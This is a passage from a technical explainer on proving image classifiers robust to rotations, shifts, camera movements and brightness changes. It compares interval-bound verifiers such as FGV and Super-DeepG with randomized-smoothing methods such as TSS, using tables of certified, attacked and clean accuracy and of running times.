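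Short intervals are more useful than elaborate enclosures. With intervals of 6° on MNIST, the double lines of Batten and colleagues certify 91% of the digits in 28 seconds each, and Super-DeepG certifies 86%. With intervals of 1°, Super-DeepG certifies 98% in 0.40 seconds.

Each extra parameter multiplies the number of proofs. Shifts of up to 1 pixel horizontally and vertically need 10 × 10 = 100 boxes. The rotations and shifts in the usual grid search on MNIST, up to 30° and 3 pixels, would need 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 boxes at the same interval lengths. If each took as long as a box in the shift test, one digit would take 12 minutes and the whole test set 84 days. The real times would probably be longer, because finding the correction also takes longer with three parameters.

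### What the proofs imply about grids

The share of off-grid failures is at most the grid accuracy minus the certified accuracy. Where nobody has run a grid search, the clean accuracy can take the place of the grid accuracy, because it is never lower if the grid includes the unchanged image. This gives a looser limit:

off-grid failures ≤ clean accuracy − certified accuracy

For MNIST rotations, the difference is zero. The network classifies 98 of the 100 digits correctly, and it still classifies all 98 correctly at every angle up to 30° either way, so there were no failures for even a very coarse grid to miss. This is weaker evidence about MNIST in general, because finding no failures among 98 random images is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

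For CIFAR-10 rotations, at most 9 of the 100 images can be off-grid failures. The true number is probably lower, because the 9 also include any images that fail at a grid angle and any safe images that the program could not prove safe.

On the much larger test sets of Yang, Laurel and colleagues, the limits are 5 points for MNIST rotations and 17 points for CIFAR-10 rotations. These limits are looser because FGV's boxes leave more safe images unproved.

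### Where small boxes stop helping

Cohen and colleagues also ran FGV on the CIFAR-10 network that hadn't been trained for it, with ever shorter intervals:

| Program | Interval | Intervals per image | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 10,000 | 6% | 0.57 |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 19% | 5.39 |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 1 million | 23% | 44.4 |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 10 million | 23% | 443 |
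| Super-DeepG | 1° | 20 | 65% | 1.90 |

It's odd that FGV stalls at 23%. As the intervals shrink, each box should shrink towards a single image, and the bounds on the scores should approach the true scores. Super-DeepG has proved 65% of the images safe, so in exact arithmetic FGV should eventually reach at least 65%. Rounding may be part of the reason. A rotation of 0.000002° moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by less than a millionth of a pixel, which is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near the corner's coordinates. This is a guess, and the cause could also be an unnoticed difference in how the two programs handle the images.

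On networks trained for FGV, the two programs certify about the same share of images. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, FGV certifies 63.2% with intervals of 0.0002° in 1.04 seconds per image, and Super-DeepG certifies 63.1% with intervals of 0.0125° in 0.97 seconds. On MNIST, both certify about 94%, but FGV takes 0.002 seconds and Super-DeepG takes 0.17. Cohen and colleagues chose Super-DeepG's intervals to match FGV's certified accuracy, so shorter intervals might certify more images.

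With Super-DeepG, the network trained for FGV needs intervals of 0.0125° to reach about the same certified accuracy that the other CIFAR-10 network reaches with intervals of 1°. This suggests that training a network for one kind of enclosure doesn't make it easier to verify with every other kind.

### Larger images

Proofs are much harder on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Cohen and colleagues tested two kinds of network. The seven-layer networks trained for FGV are easier to verify, but they classify only about a quarter of the unchanged images correctly. The other network comes from the 2024 VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification programs, and was not trained against geometric changes. Its results come from 100 images.

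| Network and transformation | Clean | FGV certified | Super-DeepG certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for FGV, rotation up to 5° | 26.0% | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| Trained for FGV, scaling up to 2% | 26.1% | 15.2% | 15.9% |
| Trained for FGV, shear up to 2% | 27.3% | 18.7% | 19.4% |
| VNN-COMP, rotation up to 5° | 59% | 10% | 18% |
| VNN-COMP, scaling up to 2% | 59% | 35% | 36% |
| VNN-COMP, shear up to 2% | 59% | 47% | 48% |

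The VNN-COMP network has the higher certified accuracy in five of the six comparisons, despite having no geometric training. It classifies so many more images correctly to begin with that it can lose more of them in certification and still score higher. For rotations, FGV ran out of memory with intervals shorter than 0.0002°, while Super-DeepG used intervals of 0.02° and took 3.73 seconds per image.

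Rotations leave the largest gap. Of the 59 images that the VNN-COMP network gets right, Super-DeepG proves 18 safe for rotations of up to 5° and leaves the other 41 undecided. The certified accuracy is therefore 18%, but a grid search could report anything from 18% to 59%.

Among networks trained for FGV, a bigger one does somewhat better. A WideResNet (a residual network with wide layers) that Yang, Laurel and colleagues trained this way reached 32.2% clean and 17.4% certified accuracy for the same rotations. This is still far below what anyone would want in a working system.

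### When a proof fails

If an image isn't proved safe, it may be a real failure, or it may be safe and the bounds too loose. We can't tell which from the score bounds alone. If the lower bound on the margin is −0.3, some rotated image may really have a negative margin, or the true minimum may be 2 and the bound may be lower because of looseness introduced by the enclosure and the ReLUs.

A counterexample from VENUS doesn't prove that the network fails on a real rotation or shear, because the enclosure can also contain images that no rotation or shear produces. Batten and colleagues tested 50 digits under shears on a small two-layer network. VENUS found counterexamples for 80% of the digits when the enclosure used single lines, and proved 26% safe when it used double lines. These percentages add up to 106%, so at least 3 digits are in both groups. Both enclosures contain every real sheared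 image of a digit, so the counterexamples for those digits were not real sheared images.

To check a counterexample, a tester can find the parameter value it corresponds to, transform the original image with that value and run the classifier on the result. If the classifier gets it wrong, the failure is real. Otherwise, the tester can split the interval and try again.

Failed proofs are also useful because they show where to look. If proofs succeed on 19 of 20 intervals, any failure must lie in the remaining 1°, which a grid with 0.001° spacing can cover in 1,000 forward passes. Splitting only that interval also adds far fewer proofs than splitting all 20. If the margin stays well above zero on the dense grid, proofs over shorter intervals will probably succeed. If it comes very close to zero, the intervals may need to be extremely short, and if it reaches zero, no interval length will work.

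### Steering angles and moving cameras

The same scheme works for networks that output a number instead of a class. Yang, Laurel and colleagues tested networks that compute a steering angle from a 66 × 200 pixel road photograph, rotating the photograph by up to 2° in either direction. FGV bounds the steering angle for each interval of rotation angles, and the lowest and highest of these bounds hold for the whole range.

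For a network with ordinary training, the bounds were 180° apart, so they ruled out nothing. Training for FGV reduced the average distance between the bounds to 5.43°. The resulting network had a certified worst-case error of 8.05°. Its average error on unchanged images was 5.36°, lower than the 6.07° of the network with ordinary training but higher than the 4.85° of another network trained with a standard method for reducing overfitting. These proofs cover one photograph at a time, so they don't show that a car stays in its lane, where each steering error changes what the camera sees next.

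Real cameras also tilt and turn, which changes the perspective. Durand and colleagues extended the method of Batten and colleagues to these movements for flat objects such as road signs and runways. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, which sends the point (u, v) to a new horizontal position

u′ = (a·u + b·v + c)/(g·u + h·v + k)

with a similar formula for the vertical position. The numbers a to k depend on the camera's position and direction. Dividing by the lower expression makes distant parts of the surface look smaller. For rotations, shifts and shears within the picture, this expression is always 1.

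The division makes it harder to prove bounds on the slope, because the formula is undefined where the denominator is zero. When the camera turns sideways, the denominator reached zero only at angles of 72° or more in the images tested, far outside the ranges in the experiments. Durand and colleagues could therefore compute these bounds, called Lipschitz constants, and correct the lines as before.

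They tested networks from VNN-COMP on 100 images per dataset, for angles from 0° to 5°:

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling (the picture rotates) | 61% | 69% |
| Tilting up or down | 5% | 10% |
| Turning sideways | 25% | 7% |

For camera shifts of up to 1 metre, the share of images proved safe ranged from 21% to 83%, depending on the direction and the dataset. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the program proved no image safe under any of the six movements. Some of those signs may still be safe, because the verifier ran out of time in 178 cases and counterexamples from an enclosure may not be real camera views.

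These experiments did not split the range, which probably explains the low scores in part. For sideways turns on MNIST, the share proved safe falls from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. Wider ranges contain more real failures, but they also make the enclosures looser. Durand and colleagues name splitting as the usual remedy. Splitting would be slow here, because computing the enclosure of one CIFAR-10 image took 31 minutes on average.

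How the program fills empty space at the edges also matters. For sideways rotations of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, 34% of the images were proved safe with black edges and 42% with edges that mirror or repeat the picture. At 5°, the figures were 7% to 9%, whatever the padding.

Durand and colleagues also tested a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could prove only 16% of the test images safe for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°. The network had no robustness training, so it may actually fail on some of the images they couldn't prove safe. For camera shifts, the proofs also assume that the scene is flat and that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves. These assumptions are reasonable for a runway, but not for a street where a parked van can hide a sign.

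## Can random sampling give a guarantee between grid points?

Interval proofs get harder on larger networks because the bounds loosen with every layer. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It replaces the original classifier with a program that transforms the image in many random ways, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it the state of the art in robustness certification because it works with large networks of any design.

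### A vote over brightness changes

For an image with colour values from 0 to 1, the program draws a random number t from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, adds t to every value, and runs the original classifier. If p is the share of draws for which the classifier is correct, the majority vote is correct when p is more than half.

Now suppose the image was already brighter by γ when it arrived. The program then draws from the same bell curve, moved by γ. The two curves overlap heavily if γ is small, so the share of correct answers can't change much, however erratic the classifier is. In the worst case, all the correct answers lie at the dark end and all the wrong ones at the bright end. The share then falls to

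Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − γ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Take σ = 0.4, the value that Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, use for brightness on ImageNet, and p = 90%:

| Brightness added | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible share of correct answers | 90% | 85% | 78% | 70% | 61% | 51% |

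Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, state the general result. The vote's answer stays the same for every parameter change up to

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's share and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. In the example, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is at most 0.1, so r = 0.2 · (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.51. To cover brightness changes of up to 0.4 either way, the correct class needs just over 84% of the vote. With several parameters, r limits the length of the whole list of changes, so the safe region is a ball and not a box. The formula adapts a 2019 result by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, who added separate random noise to every pixel.

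Smoothing leaves no gaps between grid points, because the vote share has a known Lipschitz constant. With σ = 0.4, the share can change by at most about one percentage point for every 0.01 change in brightness. This limit depends only on σ, not on the network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that smoothing works with any classifier because the certificate depends only on the vote share.

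### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the vote and not to the original classifier, a distinction that *Position* (2025) also makes. Suppose the original classifier fails whenever the image is brighter by 0.11 to 0.13. Fewer than 2% of the draws land in that interval, so they hardly affect the vote, and the certificate may well be valid. But the original classifier still gets an image brightened by 0.12 wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy only if both figures refer to the smoothed classifier.

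Unlike a strictly sound method, this one can also issue a wrong certificate by chance, because the tester estimates the vote shares from a sample. For brightness, Li and colleagues use 100,000 draws and accept a 0.1% risk of error for each image, so they should expect at most 0.5 wrong certificates across their 500 test images.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If all of 1,000 draws give the correct class, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that the class's true share is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. If all of 100,000 draws do, the radius is 3.8σ, so a hundred times as many draws extend it by about half.

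The theorem applies to an ideal vote with infinitely many draws, but a deployed system takes a finite number. If the true share of the correct class is 60%, a vote of 100 draws fails to give it a majority about 3% of the time, though with 1,000 draws this almost never happens. Near the end of the certified range, the guaranteed share is barely above half, so a vote with few draws can fail there even though the certificate is valid.

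### Two rotations are not one

The argument about the moving bell curve works only if the transformation composes, meaning that brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.2 gives the same image as brightening it by 0.3. Brightness changes compose as long as pixel values aren't clipped. If a camera clips at white, a pixel at 0.9 brightened by 0.3 becomes 1.0, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. Li and colleagues certify brightness changes without clipping.

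Contrast composes if the parameter is the logarithm of the factor, because factors multiply and their logarithms add. Gaussian blur composes if the parameter is the square of the width. A blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 equals one blur of width 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. A blur can't have a negative strength, so Li and colleagues draw the random blurs from an exponential distribution. They certify 51.6% of ImageNet images for all widths up to 6 pixels, and the strongest attack they tried left 52.6% correctly classified.

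They also assume that whole-pixel shifts with mirrored edges compose, which seems doubtful. Shifting the row a, b, c, d right by one pixel pushes d out of the frame, and shifting it back fills d's place with a copy of another pixel. Cyclic shifts do compose. In any case, a tester can check whole-pixel shifts one by one.

Rotations and fractional shifts don't compose, because every transformation interpolates again. For example, shifting a single white pixel (value 1) on a black row by one whole pixel moves it intact, but shifting it twice by half a pixel spreads it first into 0.5 and 0.5, and then into 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Likewise, if someone has rotated an image by 15° and the program rotates it by another 15°, the result is blurrier than if the image had been rotated once by 30°.

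Fischer and colleagues tested whether this matters by computing the radius for rotations as if they composed, then trying random rotations within each image's radius. On CIFAR-10, they found rotations that broke the supposed guarantee for 14 of 30 images. Blacking out everything outside a central circle reduced this to 10. The violations disappeared when they replaced each pair of rotations with a single one, which suggests that interpolation was the cause. They found no violations on MNIST and one on ImageNet, but because they used only 30 images per dataset and searched only at random, this is weak evidence that the guarantee holds on those datasets.

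The vote may still be a useful defence without a proof. For rotations of up to 30°, Fischer and colleagues picked the worst of 100 random angles for each image. This left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 26% accuracy, and a vote over 1,000 rotated copies raised it to 85%. On ImageNet, the vote raised accuracy from 56% to 76%. However, they apparently chose the angles to fool the original network, so a search for angles that fool the vote could lower accuracy further.

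### Covering the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues repair the proof by measuring how far two rotations can be from one. For an image x that someone has rotated by γ and the program rotates again by β, the interpolation error is

ε = T(T(x; γ); β) − T(x; β + γ)

The size of this error is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. In the white-pixel example the changes are 0.25, −0.5 and 0.25, so the length is 0.61. Suppose the error is never longer than E. If the classifier inside the vote gives the same answer for any two images that differ by at most E, the interpolation error can't affect its answer, and the formula for r applies again.

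To make the inner classifier that stable, they smooth it too, with separate random noise on every pixel. Its prediction at each angle is then a vote over noisy copies of the image, and the final prediction is a vote over the angles. For one CIFAR-10 image, the program draws 50 random angles and runs the network on 15,000 noisy copies at each, which takes 750,000 forward passes, compared with 2 million for an MNIST image.

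To find E, they sample random values of β and compute boxes around the pixel values for small intervals of γ. E may be too small for a few values of β, so they estimate the probability ρ of this, subtract it from p_A and add it to p_B.

With a separate E for each test image, they certify 90% of MNIST images for rotations of up to 30°. On CIFAR-10 they certify 37% for rotations of up to 10° and 22% for up to 30°. (These figures correct a bug in the version published at NeurIPS.) On ImageNet they certify 16% for up to 30°, but they estimated the error from ten random rotations instead of bounding it for all rotations. That certificate holds only against someone who picks rotations at random, so it doesn't rule out failures between grid points.

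A deployed system may receive an image that is already rotated, and it never sees the original. Other certificates don't cover this case. Certified accuracy on a test set predicts how often such images will be classified correctly, but it doesn't certify any individual image received. Fischer and colleagues therefore work backwards from the received image to a range of possible values for each original pixel, and bound the error for every original within those ranges. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 10°, they could certify for 81% of the received images that the vote gives the same class as for the original. On ImageNet the reconstruction is too imprecise, giving an E of around 40 when the method can handle about 2.

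### A grid with a proof for its gaps

Li and colleagues avoid the second rotation. For rotations, their program TSS (transformation-specific smoothing) votes only over pixel noise and covers the angles with a grid:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles and rotate the original image by each.
2. Compute M, an upper bound on how far any rotated image in the range can be from the nearest of these N images.
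3. At each of the N angles, run the network on noisy copies of the rotated image and compute the radius within which the vote can't change.
4. Certify the image if the vote is correct at every angle and the smallest radius is larger than M.

Every rotated image in the range is then within M of some image on the grid, so the guarantee from the vote at that grid point applies to it too. The same covering argument turns a grid of margins into a proof, but here the noise limits how fast the classifier's answer can change, so the network's Lipschitz constant isn't needed.

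The bound M comes from a second, finer grid between each pair of neighbouring angles, plus a correction for how fast the image can change between those finer points. In Li and colleagues' example for CIFAR-10, there are 556 angles with 200 finer points in each gap. Computing the resulting 110,000 or so rotated images takes less than 2 seconds because the network isn't involved. The result can be reused for any other network.

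If the 556 angles cover rotations of up to 10° either way, they are 0.036° apart, compared with 2° in the standard grid. They need to be this close because the noise is weak. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.05 · 1.28 = 0.064. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by less than a third of one brightness level out of 255.

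Weak noise is also the main advantage over the nested vote. Interpolation error has a fixed size, and Fischer and colleagues needed noise of 0.18 to cover it for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°. Li and colleagues can make M as small as they like by adding angles, so they need much less noise. They certify 70.6% of images on that test, compared with 37% for the nested vote.

### Certified, attacked and clean accuracy

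The table compares an ordinary network with the smoothed classifier on the same 500 test images per dataset. "Attacked" is the lowest accuracy Li and colleagues found with random draws, adaptive random draws, and gradient search, each with up to 100 starting points.

| Test | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Smoothed: clean | Smoothed: attacked | Smoothed: certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
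| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | 98.6% | 11.0% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 88.6% | 65.4% | 83.2% | 76.4% | 70.6% | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 88.6% | 21.4% | 82.6% | 69.2% | 63.6% | 141 |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 74.4% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% | 2,358 |
| ImageNet, scaling up to 30% | 74.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% | 1,201 |
| ImageNet, brightness up to 0.4 | 74.4% | 18.4% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 70.0% | 45 |

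Apart from the small statistical risk, the smoothed classifier's worst-case accuracy lies between the last two percentages in each row. For ImageNet brightness, these percentages differ by 0.4 points, or two images, so the attacks found nearly all the failures. For rotations, the attacks could have missed failures on at most 0.8% of MNIST images, 5.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 7.4% of ImageNet images.

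Gradient search was usually the strongest attack with 10 starting points, but random draws sometimes did better with 100. Li and colleagues suspect this is because gradient search maximizes the loss.

On ImageNet, smoothing provides a proof, but for rotations it lowers clean accuracy by 28 points, and the smoothed classifier is less than a point more accurate under attack than the ordinary one. For scaling, it is 13 points less accurate under attack. A developer who wants the most accurate classifier and doesn't need a certificate would keep the ordinary network, although a finer search might lower its accuracy under attack further. The gain on CIFAR-10 is large, but it can't all be attributed to smoothing, because the networks used in the smoothed classifier had been trained on rotated images and the ordinary ones had not.

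Pixel noise accounts for much of the loss. With a standard deviation of 0.25 on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier gets 55.6% of unchanged images right, but only 9.8% are certified for rotations of up to 30°. At 0.5 the figures are 46.2% and 30.4%, and at 1.0 they are 32.2% and 20.0%. The noise has to be large enough for the radii to reach across the gaps between angles, but too much makes the images hard to recognize. In principle a tester could halve the noise and use about twice as many angles, since M shrinks roughly in proportion to the spacing. TSS also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which removes about a fifth of the image.

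### The price in forward passes

TSS allows up to 10,000 noisy copies at each angle. With 556 angles, one image can take up to 5.56 million forward passes, compared with 556 for an ordinary grid search at the same angles. The program usually needs far fewer because it stops sampling at an angle once the radius is certain to exceed M, and it stops processing an image at the first angle that fails.

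It still takes 39 minutes per ImageNet photograph on one graphics processor, or almost two weeks for the 500 test images. On CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, Super-DeepG certifies nearly as many images (65%, on a different network) in about 2 seconds each, with no statistical error. Smoothing makes more sense where interval proofs don't yet work, such as on full-size ImageNet photographs.

Parameters that compose add little running time. When Li and colleagues allowed brightness changes of up to 20% as well as the ImageNet rotations, certified accuracy fell from 30.4% to 26.8% and the time rose by 5%. The program adds a random brightness change to each noisy copy, so the grid doesn't need another dimension. Fractional shifts don't compose, so each would need its own grid dimension. With just 100 values for each of two shifts, the 556 angles would become 5.56 million grid points, each with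 its own vote. This makes the usual joint test of rotations and shifts infeasible for this method.

The extra computation continues after testing, because the certificate covers only the vote. Every prediction in use needs many forward passes, and certifying it typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. At an assumed ten answers a second, 100,000 passes through a vision-language model would take almost three hours. A developer also can't simply add voting to an existing network. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the smoothed classifier tends to perform poorly when the network inside it can't handle noise, and that the usual remedy is to train that network on noisy images.

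### Later methods

Later work has mostly extended the range of transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) reaches accuracies similar to TSS's on simple cases such as Gaussian blur. It also certifies other kinds of blur and pixelation, which don't compose, but with lower certified accuracy. *General Lipschitz* (2023) gives certificates for transformations that compose, alone or in combination, and works with any smooth distribution of the random parameters.

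Newer certificates for rotations of ImageNet photographs are hard to find, so the figures above date from 2020 and 2021 and come from ResNets. Voting remains in use. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) generates new views of an object in a radar image and has the classifier vote over them. With the same number of votes, this method resisted attacks better than voting over copies with pixel noise, and it improved accuracy on unattacked images. Each vote takes more computation because the program has to generate the view first. The evidence for better resistance comes from attacks, which can miss failures, so like a grid search it can overstate robustness but not understate it.
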